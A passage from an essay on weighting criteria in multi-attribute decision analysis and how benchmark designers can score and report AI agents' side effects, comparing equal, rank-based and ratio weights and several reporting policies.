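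Unlike the simulated users, real people make mistakes, especially on the close calls that a search for the flip point leads to. An interviewer should therefore repeat the decisive questions before discarding any weights.

A panel that sets weights for a benchmark has to decide which disagreements to discuss first. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, suggests starting with those whose resolution is likely to eliminate other options, so that the group doesn't have to discuss those options in detail. He also reports that participants in a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office saw the median of their individual scores before they began, and adopted it for 31 of 35 options. A panel that sees a suggested weight may also simply adopt it, and its agreement would then be poor evidence that the weight is right.

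### Simulations of weighting error

Researchers can also simulate people who have true weights but report them imperfectly. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) compared equal weights, two kinds of rank-based weights and weights from ratio judgments. Ratio weights led to better decisions than rank-based weights when the reporting errors were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when the errors were large. Ratio and rank-based weights both did substantially better than equal weights in every case. This suggests that ratios are usually worth asking for, and that a ranking is a good substitute when time is short.

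The simulated errors were random and favored no attribute. Splitting an attribute or ignoring its range biases the weights in a particular direction, so the result may overstate how well ratio judgments work when the attribute list is badly designed.

*Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) measured how often approximate weights pick the same best option as the true ones. The table compares equal weights with sum reciprocal weights, which use only the correct ranking of the criteria. Each range covers different assumptions about how people form their weights.

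| Attributes and options | Equal weights | Sum reciprocal weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 65.7–71.7% | 84.0–87.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 of each | 53.9–62.5% | 78.9–85.2% | 16.7% |
| 9 of each | 47.0–59.1% | 76.3–83.6% | 11.1% |

Knowing the order of importance therefore helps a great deal, and more so as the problem grows. The simulations are much less useful for choosing between ranking formulas. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, warn that which formula performs best depends heavily on how the simulation generates the true weights. In Lakmayer and Danielson's results for nine attributes, the rank order centroid formula finds the best option 84% of the time and rank sum 76% if people divide a fixed number of points. If people rate each attribute freely, rank order centroid falls to 76% and rank sum rises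 to 87%.

Data from real people can help here. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found the centroid formula the most accurate of three in simulations, but *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* found that it matched weights elicited from real decision makers relatively poorly. However, weights that are somewhat off can still lead to the right option. Shkurina argues in *A Monte Carlo assessment of RANCOM-ST* that the reliability of the decision is a better test than distance from the elicited weights, which the empirical comparison measured.

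### The case for equal weights

Older research suggests that none of this effort is necessary. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes defended using simple models with unoptimized weights to predict a numerical outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, from several measurements. Einhorn and Hogarth had argued in 1975 that equal weights are a sound alternative to statistically fitted ones. As Stillwell and Edwards summarize the argument, equal weights require no data to set, contain no estimation error and cannot reverse the true order of importance.

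The argument depends on how the attributes are correlated. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, works this out for two attributes that vary equally. If their correlation is r and their true weights are w and 1 − w, the squared correlation between the true scores and the equally weighted scores is

ρ² = (1 + r) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r)).

Suppose one attribute should get three times the weight of the other. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the correlation ρ between the equally weighted scores and the true scores is 0.89, so equal weights do well. If the correlation r between the attributes is −0.93, equal weights capture only about an eighth of the variation in the true scores. At that correlation, ignoring the less important attribute is better than equal weighting whenever the more important one should get over 58% of the weight.

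McClelland argues that strong negative correlations between attributes are normal in real decisions, because once a buyer has discarded the dominated options, a gain on one attribute usually means a loss on another. Stillwell and Edwards report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes. Across all the options, equally weighted scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the true scores. Among the 100 undominated options, the correlation fell to 0.51. With weights that were wrong but in the right order, it was still 0.96.

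Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. In Stillwell and Edwards's example of a car buyer, four cars remain after the dominated ones are removed, and the equally weighted scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores. Equal weights still pick the wrong car, with a value 17.3% below that of the best one. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found a similar problem in real data from a Californian motoring club, where three weighting schemes picked three different cars.

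Equal weights may therefore be enough to separate careless agents from careful ones, if careless agents do worse on everything. They are less suitable for comparing good agents, which often improve in one respect and get worse in another, as GPT-5.4 did in SABench when told to ask before risky actions.

Rare catastrophes are a further problem for equal weights. Suppose one robot starts a fire once in 1,000 runs and is otherwise perfect, while another leaves the pail out of place 10 times in 1,000. Equal weights make the second robot ten times as bad. If a fire is 1,000 times as bad as a misplaced pail, the first robot is 100 times as bad. McClelland's formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the attributes vary equally, and an attribute that is nearly always zero hardly varies. A hard limit on fires would remove the need to choose a factor such as 1,000, but equal weights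 would not.

### Reporting policies

A benchmark designer who is uncertain about the weights still has to publish a result. The table shows four ways to report runs A and B, using the interval of 70 to 130 for lamps.

| Policy | Report |
|---|---|
| One score | A loses 50, B loses 40 |
| Score with an interval | A loses 35 to 65, B loses 40 |
| Partial order | A and B are unranked |
| Profile with no total | A: two broken lamps. B: 5 litres of water, 15 minutes late, pail out of place |

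A single score is easy to use, but it doesn't show how close the verdict is to reversing. It also gives developers an incentive to choose favorable weights after seeing the results. The maker of robot A could set the weight on lamps at 75, well within the interval, and report a loss of 37.5 against robot B's 40. A designer can prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone runs an agent, along with the attributes, ranges and value curves, since changing any of these can have the same effect. The weights may still be wrong, though. The designer should also say in advance how the score will treat damage outside the ranges, or people will argue about the scoring again after the first unexpected accident.

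Intervals show the uncertainty but are easy to misread. Suppose another run breaks three lamps and does nothing else wrong. It is worse than run A under every weight, because the same lamp points apply to both. But its loss is between 52.5 and 97.5, which overlaps with run A's 35 to 65, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the two runs can't be ranked. An interval for the difference between two runs avoids this mistake. For runs A and B, the difference ranges from 5 points in A's favor to 25 in B's. A developer with a poor result can also manipulate intervals by arguing for wider ones until the result is inconclusive.

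A partial order ranks one agent above another only when every admissible set of weights gives that order. This keeps unsupported claims to a minimum, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two unranked agents. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes ways to complete such a ranking, including ordering the options by their average rank or using the average of all the admissible weights. Both bring back the assumption about how likely each set of weights is, so a designer who uses either should mark which parts of the ranking depend on that assumption.

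A profile leaves the weighting to readers, many of whom will probably just count the entries and conclude that run B is worse. Developers can also advertise whichever line favors their agent. And a profile can't rank a hundred agents or serve as a training reward unless somebody adds weights.

A benchmark could combine these policies with little extra work. It could publish the profile for each run, a score based on weights fixed beforehand, and the flip points for any close comparison. A reader would then know what each robot left behind, that run A scores worse than run B, and that the order reverses if all four lamps are worth less than twice as much as a dry floor.
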